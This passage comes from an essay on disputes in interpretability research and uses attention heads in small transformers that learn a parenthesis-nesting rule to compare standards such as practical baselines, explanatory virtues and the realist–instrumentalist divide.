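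| Practical baseline (Google DeepMind) | The head matters only if it helps with a task more than cheaper evidence does | A realistic task on which attention patterns beat simple methods |
| Explanatory virtues (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | The correlation is not a valid explanation, but suppression could be part of one | A mechanism that accounts for both results |

The demand for assumptions is partly justified here. Li and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can check parentheses with perfectly even attention, so a flattened model may apply the nesting rule through another mechanism. If that mechanism is normally inactive, the improvement is not evidence that the head suppresses the rule in ordinary runs.

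By the practical standard, examining the attention head seems unnecessary, because anyone who wants to know which rule a small model follows can test it on "())(" and a few similar strings. Attention patterns become valuable only when nobody can produce the relevant inputs in advance, the situation Li and colleagues have in mind for larger models.

Co-explanation favours an account that connects the two results. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are a side effect of training. This would connect the results, because a side effect can appear in models that follow the rule and still interfere with the rule. They reject the idea that the heads are left over from early training, because the heads are more common in models trained with weight decay, which tends to remove leftovers. They have not tested the side-effect account against their other suggestion, a malfunction on new data.

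### Disagreements about facts and about purposes

Better data would narrow some of these disputes. If researchers found that ordinary networks rarely contain dormant routes that an intervention can open, one of Lin and Liu's main assumptions would become easy to defend, and interventions would deserve more of the trust that Arora gives them. If such routes proved common, an ablation or patch alone would be much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues' case depends on whether internal signs of a rule still predict behaviour in large models.

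The dispute over full understanding is also partly factual. The DeepMind team says it would welcome a highly complex method that demonstrably worked on an important task, and Smith and colleagues would return to dictionaries if someone made significant progress on their main flaws. A circuit that explained an existing large model and passed full causal scrubbing should therefore change their minds. The OpenAI essay concedes that full understanding may be impossible but names no result that would show this. The two sides disagree less about what to do next, since DeepMind calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and the sceptical commenter wants most of that work to continue.

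Researchers also disagree when they need explanations for different purposes. Someone choosing among 50 trained models can use the head as a sign of which ones will follow the nesting rule. Someone repairing one of those models should look at the ablation, because they need to know what will happen if they change the head. Neither is mistaken about the network, so more data would not resolve their disagreement.

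Researchers also use one another's standards. Geiger, Harding and Icard tie the choice of alignment maps to prediction, and the DeepMind team accepts a correct prediction about an intervention as a proxy task. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay published at Stanford, defends the field by citing its practical results, including better steering through causal abstraction.

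No experiment could settle the disagreement between realists and instrumentalists. Suppose an attention pattern correctly predicted the rule in every model ever trained, but every ablation showed that the models didn't need the pattern. Li and colleagues would have the understanding they were looking for, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi would accept the same data and still want an explanation.
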